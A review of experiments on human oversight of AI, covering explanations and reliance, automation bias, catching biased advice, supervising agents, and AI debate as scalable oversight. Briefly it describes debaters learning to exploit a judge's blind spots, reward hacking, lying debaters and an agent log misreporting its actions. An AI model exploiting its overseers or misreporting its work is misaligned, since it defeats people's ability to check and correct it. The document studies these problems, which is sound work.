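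Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. They proposed that researchers focus less on both and instead study how to divide tasks between people and machines. An earlier meta-analysis, cited by Mishra and colleagues, also found that people given an explanation with the AI's prediction did no better than people given the prediction alone. But averages over such varied experiments could hide a benefit that appears only under certain conditions.

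Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think feedback is such a condition. They went back to the same 74 papers and noted whether participants learned the right answer after each case. Only 10 papers included such feedback, and the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they had both, it tended to do better (g = 0.3).

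The idea is plausible, because people can't learn which explanations accompany bad advice if nobody tells them which advice was bad. But the evidence is weaker than it looks from the two figures. The positive figure rests on 24 results and is compatible with no benefit (the range runs from −0.18 to 0.48). No experiment in the set gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern, though it held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study features one at a time. Feedback would also be hard to provide in lending, because a bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

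*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the same team's successor to the 2024 analysis and covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the figures, and they repeat the work as new studies appear. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35). Unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

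That finding may be consistent with the earlier one. If explanations make people follow advice more often, and the AI is usually better than they are, people will improve more over their unaided performance even if they get no better at spotting mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. They tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

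### Explanations written by language models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Both groups had help from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which was right in 80% of the cases they saw. Showing its written reasoning along with its verdict did not significantly improve either group's accuracy, but it made both groups more likely to accept its mistakes. When GPT-4 was wrong, tutors who saw only its verdict were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75% for tutors who also read its reasoning. The reasoning also raised their average time per case from about 6 seconds to 10.

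Chen and colleagues included a round without AI, though they did not ask tutors to answer each case before seeing GPT-4's answer. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, tutors working alone were wrong 52% of the time. They would therefore probably have made many of the errors that look like overreliance even without AI.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed people an AI's answer and then its explanation to separate the effects of the two. Twenty-seven people chose the missing panel in visual puzzles. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heat map. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. A second study with 100 people also found no benefit from explanations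 on these puzzles.

Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 other people LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time, and the result was very different:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
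| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations did better with both right and wrong advice, and they were the only group to outperform the AI. This is among the strongest results in favour of explanations, though each group had only 20 people and still missed more than half of the AI's errors. Vasconcelos's account could explain why the results differed from those with the puzzles. A reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question on the page, but still has to work out a pattern of shapes after reading a sentence about it. This is a guess, because Cohen and colleagues did not measure the effort of checking.

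Making explanations more persuasive does not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who read a neutral explanation and lower among those who read a persuasive one, even when it was only mildly persuasive. The comparison was exploratory, but it supports the worry that explanations designed to persuade will also persuade people to accept the AI's mistakes.

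People can check an AI's explanation against its sources. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied non-experts who judged factual claims with an AI's help and could open the evidence behind its verdict. They consistently used the evidence to check the verdict. They opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is sensible if people can recognise a flawed explanation, but one that is fluent and wrong may never prompt them to open the evidence. Participants also tried to guess how reliable each source was, although the study had deliberately removed the sources' names.

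### Right and wrong advice about used cars

In a careful test published in November 2026, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether the asking prices in real advertisements were reasonable. Three car experts determined the correct answers. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, was right about 75% of the cars the researchers selected. Half the participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. Half of each group read explanations in ordinary language.

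Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw a single verdict, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among people who also saw the separate verdicts. Mishra and colleagues describe these increases of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points as gains in appropriate reliance. They mean only that more final decisions were correct, because they did not record first decisions and so could not calculate the two rates of Schemmer and colleagues.

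The gains came from the cars the AI had judged correctly. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that explanations helped people catch errors. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, anything that made people agree more often would have raised their scores. If half the advice had been wrong, the same changes in behaviour would have raised scores by only about one point.

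Taken together, the gains are statistically significant in the one-sided test that the researchers registered in advance, but they would be borderline in a two-sided test. Every group would also have done better by accepting all of the AI's verdicts, which were right 75% of the time.

The separate verdicts did more obvious harm, cutting overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. People followed the AI more when the photographs and the technical details agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Disagreement between the two might have prompted people to look again, but it did not change their behaviour.

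An explanation can also give reasons against the AI's advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases in the standard design, receiving feedback and then rating their trust in the AI after each case. The next piece of advice came with supporting reasons if trust was low and with reasons it might be wrong if trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses, a form of cognitive forcing, also reduced overreliance. Adjusting explanations to trust requires people to report their trust after every case, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it accurately enough from behaviour. This is probably impractical for people who decide hundreds of cases a day, as a loan officer might.

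### What these experiments cannot show

The participants in these experiments are rarely people who would do the job in practice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and 20 of them used novices. Results from novices could underestimate or overestimate how well professionals such as loan officers would decide with AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. But in the study by Chen and colleagues, online participants made better decisions with AI than trained tutors did, because the tutors more often overrode correct advice.

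The tasks are artificial in ways that matter for oversight. Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI. Researchers often choose cases so that the AI is wrong a quarter or even two-fifths of the time, because they need enough errors to study, while someone overseeing a good system might see one error in an afternoon. A participant paid £2.50 to spend 17 minutes on used cars doesn't have to justify overriding the AI to a manager or meet anyone whose application she refused. Jessica Hullman and colleagues, as reported by Berger and colleagues, argue that many experiments don't give participants enough information to identify the right answer. Even a perfectly rational person would fail such a task, so it would be a mistake to blame the result on human bias.

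Some studies measure trust instead of decisions, but trust ratings are a poor substitute. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the simple visible model, but they followed it no more closely than the opaque one. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher levels. An explanation that raises trust could therefore make a doctor's decisions better or worse, depending on how much she already trusted the system and how often it is right.

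Nearly all of these experiments also measure the performance of the person who makes the decision. Telling a loan applicant that one missed payment decided her case might not make the loan officer more accurate, but it could help her find a false entry in her file. An experiment that measures only the officer's accuracy would count that explanation as a failure.

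## Experiments on whether overseers notice errors and bias

A bank officer can make accurate decisions and still be a poor overseer. If the bank's system is right about 98 of every 100 applicants, he can match that accuracy by accepting every output, but he will catch none of the system's errors. Researchers who study oversight therefore count the errors people catch and miss, or measure how much of a system's bias remains after people review its advice.

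### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computerised aid that was usually right. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), they reported that students without the aid did better at monitoring. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations when the gauges contradicted them (errors of commission).

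Suppose a bank's system picks out doubtful files for review and overlooks the woman whose direct debit failed. If the officer never opens her file, he commits an error of omission. If the system instead recommends refusing her and he signs the refusal, even though the note about the direct debit is on his screen, he commits an error of commission.

In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka's team traced omissions to lapses in vigilance, and commissions to a failure to consider other information combined with a belief that the aid had better judgement. Students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In their 2010 review of the field, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic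 AI* cites a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that the causes of automation bias include motivation, organisation and context as well as a system's design. The Act asks providers to make overseers aware of the bias, but awareness addresses only some of these causes.

The students in the flight task could always check the aid against an accurate gauge, but a loan officer rarely has such a reliable check.

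### Hits and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell a signal from background noise. An overseer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs flagged. Both rates matter because an overseer who suspects everything will miss few errors but will also reject much good work.

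Suppose the bank's system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. An officer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% catches 12 errors and misses 8. He also flags 98 of the 980 correct outputs, so 12 of his 110 flags, or about 11%, are correct. If the bank takes a closer look at every output he flags, it checks 110 files to find 12 errors. If he reverses every output he flags instead, the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 106.

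His ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones is called sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The officer's sensitivity is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. Someone who flagged correct and wrong outputs equally often would have a sensitivity of 0.

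| Officer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs flagged (of 980) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 12 | 98 | 1.53 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 24.4% | 16 | 239 | 1.53 |
| More discerning | 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 2.12 |

The suspicious officer catches four more errors than the original one but is no better at recognising them. He has only lowered his threshold, so he flags outputs on less evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes sensitivity as how different flawed and sound work look to an overseer, and the threshold as where he draws the line between them. Better information could raise an officer's sensitivity, while requiring a ten-minute report for every override would probably raise his threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test which counts only caught errors gives higher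 scores to suspicious overseers, and recommends mixing true but surprising statements with the errors.

A high threshold for reversing outputs can be reasonable when errors are rare. In this example, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If missing an error and wrongly reversing an output were equally harmful, the officer should reverse an output only on evidence at least 49 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is correct. An overseer of a system that seldom fails may therefore catch few errors and still be reasoning well.

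Rare errors also make overseers hard to assess. An officer who reviews 100 of these files will see about two errors, so his measured hit rate will usually be 0%, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which turns two hits out of two into 83%. This lets the formula produce a finite result, but the estimate is still based on only two cases.

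According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI's recommendation can change how much evidence people think is enough without changing their overall performance, whereas systems that help people weigh hypotheses leave that threshold about where it would be without AI.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

Overseers are supposed to catch unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist unfair advice.

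The researchers first recruited more than 500 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. They then trained models to predict the results. A "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" one also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans.

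Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory ("generic") one. They earned more if an applicant they chose did well. The team's earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, says that the researchers told people which kind of AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the AI's grade for each characteristic.

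The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often, but they followed both equally. In fact they hardly followed either. Even when the AI most strongly preferred one applicant, professionals chose that applicant only 55% of the time, and a coin toss would have given 50%. They would have done better by following the advice every time:

| Average result | No AI | Discriminatory AI | Fair AI |
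|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: points repaid by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Banking: points if they had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums done by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums if they had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The conference paper concludes that people showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would improve their decisions, rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement fits that conclusion. But the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, so the table may overstate what people would gain by following the models' advice on new applicants.

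Even this weak influence affected who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI tended to favour women and Germans. Those with the discriminatory AI chose Italians less often, and the change was greater among Italian professionals, who without AI had shown no bias against Italians. The results on gender are less clear. According to the report's detailed analysis, both AIs reduced the preference for women, and the discriminatory one turned it into a preference for men among male professionals. The executive summary states more broadly that the discriminatory AI introduced a bias against women.

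The fair AI did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians. People's stated preferences for certain types of applicant also influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

Afterwards, professionals rated the two AIs equally fair, although they knew which one they had used. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it, so a bank would learn little by asking its officers how critically they treat the system's scores. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests first and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

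### Equally qualified candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that biased advice had a far stronger effect. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates for a job, with four minutes for each choice. Four candidates had about equally good résumés. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and anyone who rejected that candidate had to favour one group. Each participant chose once without AI and three times with simulated recommendations of varying bias, which gave 1,526 usable decisions.

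For high-status jobs, the researchers' statistical model gave these estimates:

| Recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

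People reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and undid only about a tenth of the severe bias. Thinking poorly of the advice did not fully protect them from its influence. When severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even people who rated it as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than without AI.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, here between race and status, by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures. Their choices matched racial stereotypes less closely. For high-status jobs, for example, their preference for Black candidates was 13% higher. The overall interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was. The test also seems to have changed which candidates people preferred for which jobs, and there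 is no clear sign that it made them better at resisting a biased AI.

These results do not directly contradict the Joint Research Centre's. When four candidates were equally good, following the AI did not lower the quality of the choice, so Wilson's participants may have used it to break a tie. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw applicants who differed in income, education and interview score, and these professionals had their own views about what mattered. Wilson's participants also had little chance of noticing the bias, because each saw only three sets of recommendations.

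### Spotting bad advice without a better answer

A person can recognise that advice is poor and still not know the right answer. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) showed people pictures containing between 942 and 3,084 dots. In each of 16 rounds, people had a minute to guess the number of dots, then saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up the result. Its estimates were much too low because the dots were denser in the middle.

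Of the 1,263 people in the main comparison, some saw an explanation showing which areas the algorithm had sampled, some learned the correct number after each round, some got both and some got neither. The explanation made people follow the algorithm less, but their guesses were no more accurate and may have been less accurate. Learning the correct number also made people follow the algorithm less, and it improved their guesses. People who got both were about as accurate as those who got neither.

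Walter wrote in The Parliament Magazine that people "do not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations" even after an explanation and several rounds. The 2025 paper supports a narrower claim, since people given the explanation did move away from the bad estimates but had nothing better to use. Among people given neither the explanation nor feedback, the algorithm's low estimate was more accurate than their own average guess in 14 of the 16 rounds, so ignoring it completely would usually have been a mistake. Among those who learned the correct numbers, people's own guesses were better in 14 rounds. Feedback may have helped mainly by showing them what 2,000 dots look like.

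Another 302 people got the explanation and the correct answers, but for them, every other picture had evenly spread dots, which made the algorithm accurate. They followed the algorithm more closely on those pictures. People can therefore adjust to advice of varying quality, at least when they can see why it varies and learn the answer within a minute.

### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise an AI agent have to check a chain of actions as well as a final answer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible test, and sometimes contained a defect that the tests did not reveal. People readily caught the visible failures but often missed the other defects, even when they felt highly confident. They missed them either because they ran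 only generic checks or because they misread evidence of the defect. These misses resemble Skitka's errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem that an automated aid fails to flag. Here, the aid was the test suite.

A record of the agent's steps does not necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for everyday tasks. When the task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two.

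The team then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These figures are imprecise because only 12 people took part, but a display that speeds up checking and raises misplaced confidence could easily make oversight worse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that the checking tasks in controlled studies of oversight are mostly artificial.

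### Where overseers did catch errors

Professional recruiters in Denmark did better than the participants in most of these experiments. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at the country's largest job portal, where recruiters could look at an AI's suggested candidates before searching the database themselves. Lists that recruiters made without AI were fairer to women and men than the AI's lists, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched for more candidates.

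These recruiters had advantages over Wilson's participants. They were not limited to four minutes and five résumés, they could find people the AI had not suggested, and the system hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. However, recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on how difficult a vacancy seemed, so the comparison does not prove that combining human and AI selections caused the fairer lists.

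How often the AI fails also seems to matter. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with a better AI. Dell'Acqua called the problem "falling asleep at the wheel". If a bank improves its model, its officers may therefore become worse at catching the errors that remain.

Overseers are most useful when they know something the system does not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on oversight and found that evaluators' extra knowledge had probably contributed to its good results. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives a laboratory example. In three experiments, errors that the human noticed in the agents' work accounted for 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections.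 These figures leave out errors that nobody caught. The agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense.

A loan officer can get independent information by reading the account history or phoning the applicant, but both take time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants were asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the marks. This gives overseers their own standard, but they end up doing all the work the AI was supposed to save.

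## Experiments on judging AI systems that know more than the judge

An overseer who grades the tests herself, as most of the workshop participants did, has to be able to answer the questions. A layperson can't check an AI's answer to a hard question about surgery by working it out herself, and as AI systems improve, experts will more often be in the same position. AI researchers call the problem of supervising systems that know more than their overseers *scalable oversight*.

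The problem also affects training, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound true.

### Why AI researchers asked for social scientists

Researchers have proposed several procedures to help a judge who knows less than the AI. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, argued that studying machines alone cannot show whether these procedures work, because that depends on how people reason. A judge who sets a bias aside once someone points it out could reach better answers than she would alone, but one who accepts any argument that suits her prejudices would teach the AI to supply more such arguments. They suspected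 that help would make good judges better and bad judges worse, and did not know whether most people were good or bad judges. Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals, and Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train similar "superjudges".

AI systems in 2019 could not argue competently in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in every role. Each question would need a right answer known to the experimenter but not to the judge, a plausible wrong answer, and a few facts the judge could check. Their main worry was that such experiments would make a procedure look safer than it is. Experts may be poor liars, and an honest side that beats a poor liar might still lose to an AI that lies well.

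### How a debate works

Irving and Askell concentrated on debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had proposed as a way to train AI systems:

1. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question.
2. They take turns giving reasons and attacking each other's reasons.
3. A human judge, who knows less than either of them, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
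4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win.

Suppose one AI system argues that the bank should refuse the woman whose direct debit failed, citing her missed payment. Another argues that the bank should lend to her because its own system caused the missed payment, and quotes the note in her account history. The loan officer can look up that note in seconds, instead of reading the history for twelve minutes, and would find it missing if the second AI system had made it up.

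The officer also doesn't need to hear every possible argument, because skilled debaters choose their strongest points. If the debater that cites the missed payment loses, its other arguments would probably have lost too. This reasoning fails if one debater is much better than the other, or if the officer has nothing he can check.

Irving and Askell described several informal trials. In one, two people argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only one pixel chosen by each side. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. In a debate on theoretical computer science, however, a layperson who had been present throughout misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, judges could ask questions, and all of them identified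 the honest side.

### Early experiments found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and to choose short extracts supporting their case. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers, with the whole story available. On questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the extracts added. Adding the arguments to the extracts did not help further, as workers were then right 71.7% of the time. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, nearly a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments and chose to ignore them.

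The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the team added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They kept the better half of a group of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the judges had little to gain by abstaining, the arguments also made them confidently wrong more often.

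### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's student debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be right and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was:

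score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who assigned the right answer a probability of 90% after two extra rounds would score −0.25, while one who assigned it 10% would score −3.42. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and keeping the debate short.

The experiment compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who is told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. During a debate, they saw only 3.5% of the story on average. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. A judge who simply answered 50% would have scored −1, so by this measure judges did worse on average after questioning the adviser than they would have done without one.

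Judges had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had not made good use of the story. Judges also contributed to these errors by missing a clear argument in 38% of those debates or by stopping after one round in 25%. The ten-point gap is uncertain because the experiment was small and the researchers added consultancy months after the debates began, with a somewhat different mix of people.

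When GPT-4 took over as debater and adviser, the benefit of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, and judges were right more often in those cases (87%) than when it defended the right answer (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a benefit with AI debaters. They had a model write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. These judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished debate,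 despite Irving and Askell's experience with the misunderstood question. More confident judgments were more often right. When the researchers dropped judgments below 75% confidence from the read-only debates, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of the judgments on them were right.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on factual claims about COVID-19, a harder subject than an obscure science-fiction story because people have strong feelings about it. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. They judged each claim alone, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI adviser for three rounds, and then judged it again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultations with the single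 adviser. The sceptics improved with both, and the advantage of debate among them was too small to rule out chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, moved further from reading comprehension. Their 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, knew more than the participants but had no text hidden from them. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

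Despite the improvement, judges who are right 57.6% of the time are still unreliable, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Accuracy was higher when Carro and colleagues combined the separate verdicts of several people, giving more weight to confident ones. It rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

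### Is one adviser a fair comparison?

Debate beat consultancy in most of these experiments, but an adviser who is wrong half the time is an unusually bad one. Michael and colleagues chose it deliberately as a worst case. The detailed results from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser defended | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 89.6% |
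| Right | Wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 18.9% |

Overall, judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. At those rates, with an adviser that was right 70% of the time, judges would be right about 70% of the time, the same as after debates. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would reach 79%, but they could reach 90% by always agreeing with it.

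Debate is therefore most useful for protecting judges against the adviser's errors, a benefit that average accuracy can hide. When the adviser was wrong, judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. Anyone who asks a chatbot for advice is in this position, with no opponent to point out what the chatbot left out.

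Recchia and colleagues tested ways to help people judge advice from an AI that was usually right. In a pilot with 192 people, a language model answering alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73%. In the main experiment, 106 people judged GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could research the answers online, and half also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up. The suggestions did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This looks like automation bias persisting even when people try to check, though the experiment tested simple aids and not full debates.

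Chat records from the reanalyzed earlier work suggest how evaluators' own knowledge helped. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly. Evaluators may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest, an approach that would not catch the model's errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

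### Do judges reward persuasion?

A judge who picks the more convincing side may reward rhetoric instead of truth, just as people can be won over by a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges by varying how persuasive the debaters were. The judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. In a debate, the side arguing for the truth also becomes more persuasive, and in these experiments it benefited more than the other side did.

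Training a system over many thousands of debates applies much stronger pressure than choosing the best of 16 drafts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. The training reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns high marks without doing the task properly. But the paper predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what they can do. Debaters learned to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots much more easily than they learned to persuade the judge to accept a correct solution. Nobody has run a comparable test on human judges, whose blind spots are different.

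Even a fair and attentive judge might be unable to follow the arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that once the truth and a sophisticated lie are both too hard for a person to follow, she may have no reliable way to choose between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues, who compared oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

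### From stories to other questions

The best results come from tasks that suit debate. The answer to a question about a story is in the text, a debater can quote the relevant passage, and the judge knows that the quotation is genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a lying debater could invent a different story and the judge could not find out. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the story. An AI that reasons better than its judge may be harder to supervise than one that has only read more.

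Experiments with AI models as judges support this concern. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy across several kinds of task. But judges did clearly better with debate than without help only when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see.

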